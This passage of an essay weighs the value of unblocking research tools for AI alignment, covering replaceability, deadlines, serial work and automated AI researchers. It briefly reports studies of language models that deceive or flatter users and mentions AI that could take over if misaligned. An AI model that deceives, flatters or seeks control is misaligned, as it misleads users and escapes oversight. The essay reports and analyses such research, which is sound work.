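Suppose the tool arrives only three months early, V is 2.5 researcher-years, and the builders are so able that their best alternative would be worth 4 to the field. If the freed team adds nothing, the project loses 1.5. If that team instead builds a different tool for the same researchers, worth 3, the field gives up only 1 on balance, and the project gains 1.5.

The verdict changes again if the other team has already done three-quarters of its work when it hears the news. Only a quarter of its labour is then left to free, so F falls from 3 to 0.75 and the project loses 0.75. Announcing the work early is therefore valuable, despite the risk described above that a better team withdraws in favour of a worse one.

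When two teams are equally good and their other work would be equally useful, A and F cancel out. The teams swap jobs, so the field spends the same amount of labour on the tool whichever team builds it. Going first is then worthwhile even if it saves only a little time, provided that the second team actually stops.

The builders also give up other work now, but the team they free gets its time back only when it would have been building. If that building would have started in year 3 and taken two years, and the deadline is in year 4, half of the freed labour comes too late to help.

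The freed team's next work may also be useless or even harmful to the agenda. If its members work at an AI company and would next work on making models more capable, a funder who worries about faster AI progress should count F as negative.

### Replaceability in career advice

Career advisers have argued about the same problem for longer. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) revises an argument the organisation had used since it began. The argument was that a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations saves fewer than a hundred lives if another surgeon would have taken the post.

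Some readers of 80,000 Hours concluded that working at a good organisation achieves almost nothing, and others that a harmful job does no harm, because someone else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that this argument shows only that the true effect is smaller than the visible one, not how much smaller, and that half of a large effect is still large. The employer may also fail to find anyone else, and its first choice is probably better than its second, who is free to work elsewhere if the first takes the job. 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying this and feared that it had put some people off valuable jobs.

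The same reasoning applies to research. A tool that nobody else builds is like a post that stays empty, and a better version of a tool is like a better candidate, with an advantage that can last beyond the baseline date. But replacement weakens the case for a research project more than the case for taking a job, because a second copy of a dataset adds little to the first, while two surgeons who both have posts can operate on different patients.

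80,000 Hours still thinks replaceability should affect what people choose. Its *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* recommends neglected problems and careers because in crowded areas someone else would more often have done the same thing soon afterwards. This is a sensible first guess, but a crowded area may also have many more researchers waiting, like the fifty laboratories that wanted the microscope.

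A further difficulty is that someone else might have done the freed team's new work anyway. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, describes how solving a problem yourself means that it gets solved somewhat earlier and that somebody else later does something different, which yet another person might have done. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, a forum post, likewise criticizes people who compare themselves only with their immediate replacement, because that replacement leaves a gap, which someone less able fills, and so on.

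For the tool, this means F may be smaller than it seems. The freed team might start a project worth 3 that a third team was about to begin. The third team then moves to a fourth project, and so on, until the field ends up completing one extra project, probably one of the least valuable. If that project is worth 1, and no project gets much better by changing teams, F is 1 and the original example shows a loss of 0.5.

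Likewise, if another team would soon have done the builders' alternative work, A is also too high. Asking who else would have done the project without asking the same about the alternative can make the project look worse than it is. An estimator who can't follow either chain very far should at least follow both for the same number of steps.

### An earlier finish, or more work by the deadline

So far every researcher-year has had the same value, but its worth depends on how much of the agenda remains when the deadline comes. Suppose that the 40 researchers have 200 researcher-years of work left. With the tool from the start they get through 50 a year and finish in 4 years. With the tool a year later, they do 40 in the first year and 50 in each year after that, and finish in 4.2 years. The early tool brings the end forward by about ten weeks. What it changes at the deadline depends on the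 date:

| Deadline | Work done with the early tool | Work done otherwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 years | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| 4.1 years | 200 | 195 | 5 |
| 6 years | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With a deadline in three years, the agenda is unfinished whether or not the tool arrives early, but the early tool has added ten researcher-years of completed work. With a deadline in six years, the researchers finish either way, and the early tool only lets them finish sooner. The formula gives the same result. The early tool adds ten researcher-years of output in the first year, but during the slower field's last ten weeks of work, the faster field has already finished. Those weeks subtract ten researcher-years, so the total is zero if all output has equal weight.

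An earlier finish can still be worth a lot. If the agenda leads to a vaccine, finishing ten weeks earlier may save many lives. It also frees the 40 researchers to do something else during those weeks, which is about eight person-years of work. But if the agenda leads to a method for making some future AI system safe, nobody can use the method until that system exists. If the field would have finished the method before then anyway, and the researchers have nothing else useful to do, the early tool is worth nothing.

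The time gained is worth nothing only if the downstream work would also have caught up by the deadline. It isn't enough that someone else would have built the tool by then. In the example with the three-year deadline, others would have built it two years before the end, and the field would still have been ten researcher-years behind.

The value of the time gained also depends on whether part of an agenda is useful without the rest. If each researcher-year makes AI systems a little safer, ten more are worth something at any point before the work is complete. If the method works only when complete, the tool makes a difference only if the deadline falls in the ten weeks between the finishing dates with and without it, and then it is worth as much as the whole agenda.

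Nobody knows the deadline for AI alignment, so an estimate has to average over possible dates. If every date in the next ten years is equally likely, the early tool adds 3.6 researcher-years of completed work on average. This is well below the best case of 10 because the field would have finished anyway in more than half of the possible futures. If a method works only when complete, the tool helps only if the deadline falls in the decisive ten weeks. The chance of that is 2 per cent, so the tool is worth 2 per cent of the whole agenda. That could be a large amount for a single tool if the agenda prevents a catastrophe, but the estimate depends on guesses about the spread of dates and how much work remains.

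Average time gained can mislead for the same reason. Suppose an agenda can't advance without a certain tool and has a year to spare before the deadline. One team is certain to deliver the tool six months sooner than others would. For a second team, there is a 90 per cent chance that others would deliver the tool just as soon and a 10 per cent chance that they would need five more years. The expected gain is six months in both cases, but the first team changes nothing by the deadline, while the second has a one in ten chance of saving the agenda. When there is time to spare, protecting against a long delay is worth more than a small but certain gain.

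Discounting gives less weight to benefits the later they come, so finishing earlier is worth something even if it has no other advantage. At 3 per cent a year, finishing ten weeks sooner adds about 0.6 per cent to the value of the finished agenda. Discounting also reduces the value of the whole agenda if its benefits are distant. At the same rate, a benefit twenty years away counts for only 55 per cent of its full value. A constant yearly chance that the deadline arrives has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, so an estimate that uses both may count the same risk twice.

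### What a year of science is worth

The most detailed published attempt to compare two such histories concerns science as a whole. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks how much worse off people would be if all science stopped for a year and then resumed.

Little would change for a long time. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to affect technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide. After 74 years, income growth from technology would slow from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent for one year, and everyone living after that would be about 0.25 per cent poorer. Death rates would also stay a little higher, since Clancy attributes about 56 per cent of the gains in life expectancy to science.

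The drop from 1 to 0.75 per cent itself depends on a judgement about replacement. Clancy assumes that inventions drawing directly on science account for 30 per cent of the value of technological progress, and those drawing on it indirectly for another 50 per cent. Because inventors would go on developing what they already had in a year without new science, he supposes that the first group would lose half its value and the second a fifth, which would reduce the total by 25 per cent. He calls the first of these assumptions a bit arbitrary.

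Clancy gives distant benefits less weight because he assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, for example through advanced AI or a catastrophe, that past trends are no longer a guide to the future. He does not treat future people as less important. The chance that no such change happens within 74 years is 22 per cent, so benefits that begin then start at 22 per cent of their full weight.

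In his baseline model, a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving one dollar each to 331 people who earn $50,000 a year. Higher incomes alone account for 68 of the 331, better health for 175, and the combination of the two for 88. In his preferred model, the total is about 70. The value of a year can therefore change greatly with the modelling choices, even when the length of the delay is fixed.

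Faster science also brings dangerous discoveries forward. In an interview excerpted in Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Clancy imagines reforms that make science 10 per cent faster, so that after ten years it is about a year ahead. If a cheap genetic engineering technology that anyone could misuse was due in year ten, it would also arrive about a year early, and people would live with the danger for that extra year.

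His report weighs this cost with the example of a parent who can pause science for a year. Without the pause, the child faces one more year with a chance d of dying from an engineered virus. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. In return, the science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 per cent through income and 0.261 per cent through health. The cost equals the benefit when 2d is 0.386 per cent, so the break-even value of d is about 0.2 per cent. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, who also benefit, that value rises to about 0.26 per cent.

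The full baseline model puts this point at roughly 0.15 per cent. Clancy uses forecasts from a tournament to estimate the extra yearly risk. The estimate is about 0.002 per cent using forecasts from people with a good forecasting record, and about 0.04 per cent using those from specialists in biological risk, of whom there were only fourteen. Science is still worth speeding up under either estimate, although the specialists' figure lowers its estimated return from 331 to 239.

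These results leave out the chance that an engineered virus ends civilisation. The specialists' estimate of the extinction risk was about 140 times the other forecasters' estimate. Whether a year gained is a benefit can depend on which estimate of this small probability is right. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figure and values the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare should prefer not to speed up science at all.

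Clancy's estimates do not apply directly to a single tool. They concern a case where all science stops and no other laboratory can step in, whereas other laboratories may replace one team's tool within months. He also assumes that additional science is worth as much as today's average science. A funder of biological tools might use his figures as a rough guide to the value of downstream work, but would still have to estimate how much extra work a tool makes possible and for how long.

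These figures are even less suitable for AI alignment. The baseline model assumes that pausing science would not affect what happens after the world changes radically, so that period makes no difference to the comparison. Alignment research is meant to change that period. The results also depend heavily on the assumed 2 per cent yearly chance of radical change. Clancy based most of that figure on a panel whose members in 2023 put the probability of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent. Raising the yearly chance to 5 per cent reduces the weight of benefits 74 years away from 22 per cent to about 2 per cent.

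To value alignment work in the same units, we would need to know how much one more researcher-year lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has measured this. A funder choosing between two alignment tools can often avoid the question. If both would help the same agenda before the same deadline, the funder can compare them in researcher-years of completed work. The comparison is much harder when the tools serve different agendas, because the funder has to judge which agenda is more likely to matter.

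## When early work matters and when waiting is better

A funder who knows the value of finishing a year sooner still has to decide when to pay for the work. A team could build a tool now, or work on something else for five years and then build it with better equipment and a clearer idea of who needs it.

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord examined this choice for work on existential risk, which he expected to continue for decades. He described an effect he called nearsightedness, which favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the less we know about its shape, its likelihood or the best way to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger or policy work mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She could not have known this at the start, but she would have achieved more by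 doing the work later.

Ord set four effects against it:

- Course setting. A movement that is training specialists when it needs generalists loses less if it finds out early.
- Self-improvement. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Ord counted only improvements that last and take little effort to keep up.
- Growth. Invested money might pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. An hour spent recruiting people who then recruit others could produce a hundred later hours, though this slows once the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.
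- Serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research is similar. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could have ten times as much. He gave no calculation, but a few ordinary doubts can lower the value that far. Suppose there is an even chance that a researcher has picked the right danger, an even chance that she has picked the right approach to it, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work. If later tools would also halve the effort, her work now is worth a sixteenth of what it would be worth once those questions are settled and the tools exist.

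Someone estimating the value of unblocking research can easily double-count the chance that others would have done the work. The time gained already accounts for that chance, so they should not discount for it again.

Ord was also writing about a distant deadline. He cited a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The danger is now nearer and should be easier to see, so nearsightedness is probably a weaker reason to discount early work now. Even in 2014, he accepted that some research had to come early, to find out whether the risk was credible and to attract academics to the subject.

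### General tools and narrow ones

Building a general tool is a kind of self-improvement for a whole field. Inspect, the software for testing AI models, is useful whichever dangerous ability turns out to matter, so little of the effort is wasted if researchers guess wrong about which one will. Gemma Scope is closer to specific research because its autoencoders fit only certain Gemma models and lose much of their value if researchers change models or give up the method.

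Some tools that look general fail Ord's test of lasting with little upkeep. A library for inspecting language models may need new code for every new family of models. If its maintainers leave after two years, the field may get only about two years of benefit, however early the library appeared. A precise definition needs hardly any upkeep, but a field that adopts a bad definition early may have to redo the work it has built on it.

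Other unblocking results help researchers choose what to work on. If 20 researchers are working on a method that will fail, a test that reveals this a year sooner frees 20 researcher-years for something else. The same test is worth much less after they have moved on.

For a particular tool, we can put nearsightedness into numbers. Take again the tool that adds 10 researcher-years of output in each year that the field has it. Suppose it would cost 6 researcher-years to build now but only 3 next year, and that by next year the field will know whether it wants the tool at all. Let q be the chance that it does, and assume that nobody else will build the tool in the meantime. Building now adds 10q to output and costs 6. Waiting costs 3q, because the team then builds only if the field wants the tool. Building now is better when

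10q − 6 > −3q,

which means when q is above 6/13, or 46 per cent. If the tool would add only 2.5 researcher-years in the first year, because few of its users are truly held up, waiting is better even when the field is certain to want it.

### A deadline that might come early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do some specific research early. If advanced AI arrives in ten years rather than forty, far fewer people who have not yet heard of the problem will have had time to work on it, so each person working today makes up a larger share of the total effort.

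How much that matters depends on how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumes that we hardly know how hard the problem is. Someone who can't say whether it needs 10 researcher-years or 100,000 might think the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total the problem will receive. On these assumptions, 10 extra researcher-years raise the chance of success by about 1 percentage point if the total is 100, but by only 0.1 point if it is 1,000.

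His model compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here v is the value of a little extra work, p the probability of the scenario, n how well work done today fits the eventual problem, and r the total work the problem will have received when the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others:

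| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Fit of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work received, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

He then tried the opposite assumption about future effort, that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total work done on a problem by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. An extra year of work therefore counts for more on the problem that has received less work so far. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. On this assumption, work on the early scenario is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later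 one, so work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the models and tentatively concludes that early scenarios deserved more attention than they were getting. The estimates don't justify a much stronger conclusion, because their product ranges from 0.12 using the lowest figures in the table to 153 using the highest.

His argument strengthens the case for a tool only if researchers can use it before the early deadline. If that deadline is ten years away, a tool that takes one year to build can be used for nine. A tool that takes nine years to build in practice contributes to the later scenario, even if its builders are worried about the early one.

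### Work that more people cannot speed up

Cotton-Barratt's model adds up all work on a problem as if researcher-years were interchangeable. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime alignment theory group, offered a toy model in which they aren't interchangeable, as part of an argument against speeding up AI progress in return for safety results.

Suppose aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten a chain.

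If AGI is 26 years away, 40 people are enough. Four of them work on the chains, and the other 36 each do five of the five-year pieces in turn, so everyone finishes after 25 years, with a year to spare. Now suppose that all 900 person-years of parallel work could be done at once, but that this would bring AGI forward by two years. The team of 40 would lose only 80 person-years of working time in exchange for the 900. The field would still fail, because each of the four chains would be a year short when AGI arrives, with 996 of the 1,000 person-years done.

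A larger team would not rescue the chains. With 24 years left and 180 people for the parallel work, different kinds of help have very different results:

| Help | Person-years saved | Longest chain | Finished in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 years | No |
| All the parallel work | 900 | 25 years | No |
| Three years off one chain | 3 | 25 years | No |
| Two years off every chain | 8 | 23 years | Yes |

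Time saved on the longest chain of dependent steps, the critical path, brings the final result forward by the same amount, but time saved elsewhere may not bring it forward at all. When several chains are tied for longest, shortening one does not help until somebody shortens the others, so a tool that every chain needs is worth much more than an equally good tool for only one.

The tool's arrival date can matter as much as the time it saves. Suppose 26 years remain and none of the four chains can begin without a certain tool. All four finish in time if it arrives in month 11, but none does if it arrives in month 13. A tool for the parallel work, however, could arrive years late without harm, as long as 180 people are available for the last five years.

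That last condition matters because if only 30 people were ever available for the parallel work, it would take 30 years and become the longest part of the project. A tool that sped up that work would be valuable, and shortening the chains alone would not help. So a funder needs to know how many people a field will have and how its steps depend on one another.

Soares expects work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of how minds pursue goals, to be the most serial, and work close to observing how present systems behave to be the most parallel. He compares the conceptual work to general relativity, which he thinks required someone to rethink the subject alone for years. He adds that sometimes a new generation has to learn a field's half-right ideas before anyone sees what is wrong with them. He thinks even 25 years is fast if alignment needs several rounds of this.

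### Objections to the serial argument

One reader objected that giving priority to serial work assumes somebody who knows everything is assigning researchers to problems. Researchers may be able to learn which steps matter only by doing work that looks parallel. If a hundred small experiments showed that one of Soares's four chains was unnecessary, they would save 25 years of work that no theorist could have sped up. A funder who paid only for work that looked serial would miss that saving.

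The same reader noticed that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can often go faster when more people join in, as it has in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that many engineers could work in parallel once somebody found a framework. The reply is reasonable if a framework has to come first. But people who expect practical methods to improve step by step, without a complete theory, will think the longest chain is much shorter.

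Another difficulty is that researchers can sometimes shorten a chain or split it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion, collects suggestions for doing this, starting with relieving the theorist of other tasks, even cooking and mowing the lawn. Trammell (2026) describes larger possibilities in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive must find, install and test one improvement after another, no matter how many engineers there are. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology.

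A simulator like this may be among the most valuable kinds of unblocking research because it turns serial work into parallel work. Some steps will still have to happen in order, though. Trammell points out that the computations within an experiment often have to wait for earlier ones, and that more computers allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. He also says that researchers have barely studied how quickly research becomes easier to divide, so nobody can say how much such tools would add.

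Some theory may also have to wait for more advanced systems. One of Soares's readers pointed out that researchers can't interpret the patterns a small network learns from handwritten digits, but can interpret most of those in a deep network trained on ImageNet. Theorists who had only the small network to study might have worked for years without making progress. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* describes the extreme case, safety work that people couldn't or didn't do until the last moments before dangerous systems run. One example is checking what would happen if a particular line of the final code had a bug.

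Waiting for the real system can leave too little time to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers have to prepare defences before they have clear evidence of the abilities they are defending against. Soares thinks that once the real systems exist, only a few years will be left for the work, even if thousands of people join it.

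Bostrom (2026) considers the timing of superintelligence in terms of people's own interests in surviving and living well. He finds that many settings of his models favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This depends on his ethical starting point, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But if a pause is likely, there is reason to build some tools early. Suppose developers stop for six months to test a new system and need four of those months to build the tests. If the tests are ready beforehand, the developers have six months for testing instead of two.

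The last objection is that Soares doesn't estimate how large the effect is. A reader pointed out that nearly everything researchers do changes the date of AGI a little, and that other effects may often be larger. This is hard to see in the toy model because it places the deadline a year after the chains finish. Suppose instead that the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 30-year period that includes the finishing date. Moving AGI forward by a week then has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of changing whether the chains finish in time, and moving it forward by two years has a 1 in 15 chance. The chances are the same for a tool that shortens every chain by a week or by two years. Serial time is still valuable, but a small amount of it doesn't necessarily outweigh every other benefit.

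### Planning for several dates at once

Twelve years after his first account of timing, Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. When Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026, his median was still 2038, and he could not rule out that such AI would arrive within nine months.

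Even people known for early forecasts give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord recommends giving early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and academics give them too little extra weight, while people who already work on AI risk may give them too much and neglect projects that take more than five years to produce benefits.

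His example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at 1 in 5, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if somebody's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take AI into account.

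An unblocking tool usually loses more value than a book, because its value comes from work that others do afterwards. Suppose that a tool takes two years to build, its users need a year to learn it, and their research takes another five. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years and an even chance that it arrives by 2038, which suggests a chance of around 1 in 3 within those eight years. The tool then keeps about two-thirds of its expected value if the research is useful only when complete, and more if partial results help.

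Long waits also make narrow tools riskier. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and he expects the next nine years to change the main technologies and perhaps the leading companies. He therefore advises people planning for later dates to be less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world. For example, a tool tied to one company's current models may be an excellent choice for 2028 but useless by 2035.

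In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader accepted much of the argument but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines, because work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI arrives sooner. This seems right for tools when the quick version is also general. A testing program that takes six months to build and that others can extend is useful on either date, but a set of autoencoders for one current model may not be.

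### When to start

An early start is most likely to pay under these conditions:

- Downstream researchers must take many steps in order after the tool arrives, and the remaining time is not much longer than those steps require.
- The tool would still be useful after a change of method or model, and somebody will maintain it.
- The result could show that many people are working on something that will fail.
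- The deadline might come before many others have joined the field, and the tool can be ready well before then.

Waiting is usually better if the users can't begin until some other input arrives, or if nobody can specify the tool without seeing a more advanced system. It is also better if many people could do the work quickly later, or if the tool would be out of date before anyone reached the step that needs it. Waiting also makes sense if the cost of building the tool is falling rapidly, for instance because AI systems are taking over the labour, and downstream researchers would lose little in the meantime.

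It is often best to start with a small part of the work. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the field wants the tool in the example, which takes 6 researcher-years to build now or 3 next year. Building now is then only half a researcher-year better than waiting. But suppose a few weeks' trial with two laboratories, taking half a researcher-year of work, could settle the question. The team could then build at once if the field wants the tool and stop if not, which would be worth 2.5 researcher-years more than building straight away.

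## Whether later AI systems will do the work sooner and more cheaply

AI systems may eventually build many research tools faster and more cheaply than people can. If so, the baseline date for a tool depends on when a capable enough system appears, as well as on what other teams are doing. This matters most for obscure work, where few other people are trying to solve the problem. Once an AI system can build the tool, only one user has to ask for it and pay for the computing. A project that no other team would have finished for ten years might therefore make the tool available only two years sooner.

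### The waiting calculation

Suppose a task takes a team of people 12 months, and a future AI system will do it in one month. Having the team start now brings the result sooner only if the system will not be available for more than 11 months. Planners of interstellar flight face a similar choice, because a faster ship that leaves decades later may overtake one that leaves today.

Delivering sooner doesn't by itself justify the work. If a is 14, the AI system delivers in month 15, so a team that finishes in month 12 has spent a year to gain three months. If another human team would otherwise have done the work, finishing first would also free that team for other projects. Finishing before an AI system frees only a month of computing, so the three months have to be worth nearly as much as the best other use of the team's year.

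The calculation also assumes that people can use the system's output at once. If they need four months to check it, the result arrives in month a + 5, and starting now is quicker whenever a is more than 7. (The team's 12 months already include its own checking.)

Partial results also favour an early start. Suppose after six months the team can release a rough version that gives users half the benefit. By month 12 those users have had the equivalent of three months with the finished tool, so the AI system would have to deliver the finished tool by month 9 to match that.

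| Assumption | Starting now is better if a is more than |
|---|---|
| People can use the AI system's output at once | 11 months |
| They need four months to check it | 7 months |
| The team can release a half-useful version in month 6 | 8 months |
| Both of these | 4 months |

Nobody knows a in advance, but a team that has already started can change its plans when the system appears. Suppose a is equally likely to be 6 or 36 months. If everyone waits, the result comes in month 7 or month 37, an average of 22 months. If the team starts now and hands over the remaining work as soon as the system arrives, the result comes in month 6.5 or month 12, an average of just over nine months. Nearly all of this gain comes from the case where the system is late, so starting early mainly protects against the system arriving later than forecast.

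Such forecasts can change quickly. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that better tooling for existing models could make one line of work three to five times as fast as a year earlier. Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The work had moved from toy models to real ones, where each experiment takes longer and the results are harder to judge.

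Laboratories also need time to fit a new system into their work. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who imagines one year with AI that speeds up research threefold and another with AI that speeds it up tenfold. He thinks delays and other difficulties might halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years of progress. Preparing the software and working methods beforehand could recover part of that loss, and would itself be unblocking research.

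### What automated researchers have done so far

The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

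For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed its own and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that significantly damaged its general abilities. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

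For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher earned $150 an hour.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, however, because they tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and people's results as directly comparable.

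An early trial was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on that data scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although it has published the code and benchmarks.

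OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, and they concern its staff's everyday work. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures running time, so a day spent on a pointless experiment counts as much as a day spent fixing a serious bug. The agents' success rate has risen, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a very small share of the agents' output.

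*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on open-ended questions from two papers. The papers' researchers, who collaborated on the test, had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made them public. One paper asked how language models take on personas and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and hardware for experiments. One author from each paper then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

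The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The papers still scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and wrote up negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats rather than starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared.

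Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models.

Anthropic's better results probably come from the difference in tasks, since the agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Chen's agents learned soon after each half-hour of training whether a method had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. In the waiting calculation, *a* may already be zero for some problems for which people have defined a score, but it is still unknown for open questions.

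### Whether human work now still counts

Some people expect AI systems to do most of the relevant work shortly before the deadline, and conclude that alignment research done by humans now has little value. People often make a similar argument against research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. They argue that aligned AI systems can do that research if alignment succeeds, and that the research won't help much if alignment fails.

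*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI will do it later should also discount alignment research, since leading AI companies plan to hand much of that work to AI systems too. One reader answered that they already discounted alignment research for this reason.

To be consistent, we have to apply the same reasoning to both fields, but we can still discount their work by different amounts. Somebody has to make the first automated researchers trustworthy before anyone can rely on them, so at least that part of alignment can't wait. The post accepts that alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference, and its only objection is that people exaggerate the gap.

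It also gives reasons for people to do some of both kinds of research now. They need practice to recognise good work and to supply examples for training AI systems. They may find out how hard the problems are, and so whether developers should avoid deploying certain systems. If each AI system helps to align the next, mistakes in the initial human input could affect every later system.

How much to discount human work depends on how it combines with the work of AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get from those systems.

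Suppose people have done 50 researcher-years of groundwork and AI systems will later contribute the equivalent of 1,000. In the additive model, five more researcher-years of groundwork raise the total from 1,050 to 1,055. In the multiplicative model, each researcher-year of groundwork might let AI systems do 20 researcher-years of useful work, so the same five would raise the AI systems' output from 1,000 to 1,100.

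One reader objected that human understanding of a subject won't limit research for long, and thought people should instead work on ways to oversee more powerful systems, which would help with every research problem. Another participant replied that without more fundamental research, nobody can measure whether such oversight makes a system safe enough.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on which model is closer to the truth. They gave 30 runs of their agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that human direction did not multiply what the agents achieved on these problems.

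The agents seem to have needed earlier research and good tests more than suggestions. When they optimised for one benchmark instead of several, their results did not generalise. Without the survey of earlier methods, they closed 21 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy instead of 29 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

### When checking is the limit

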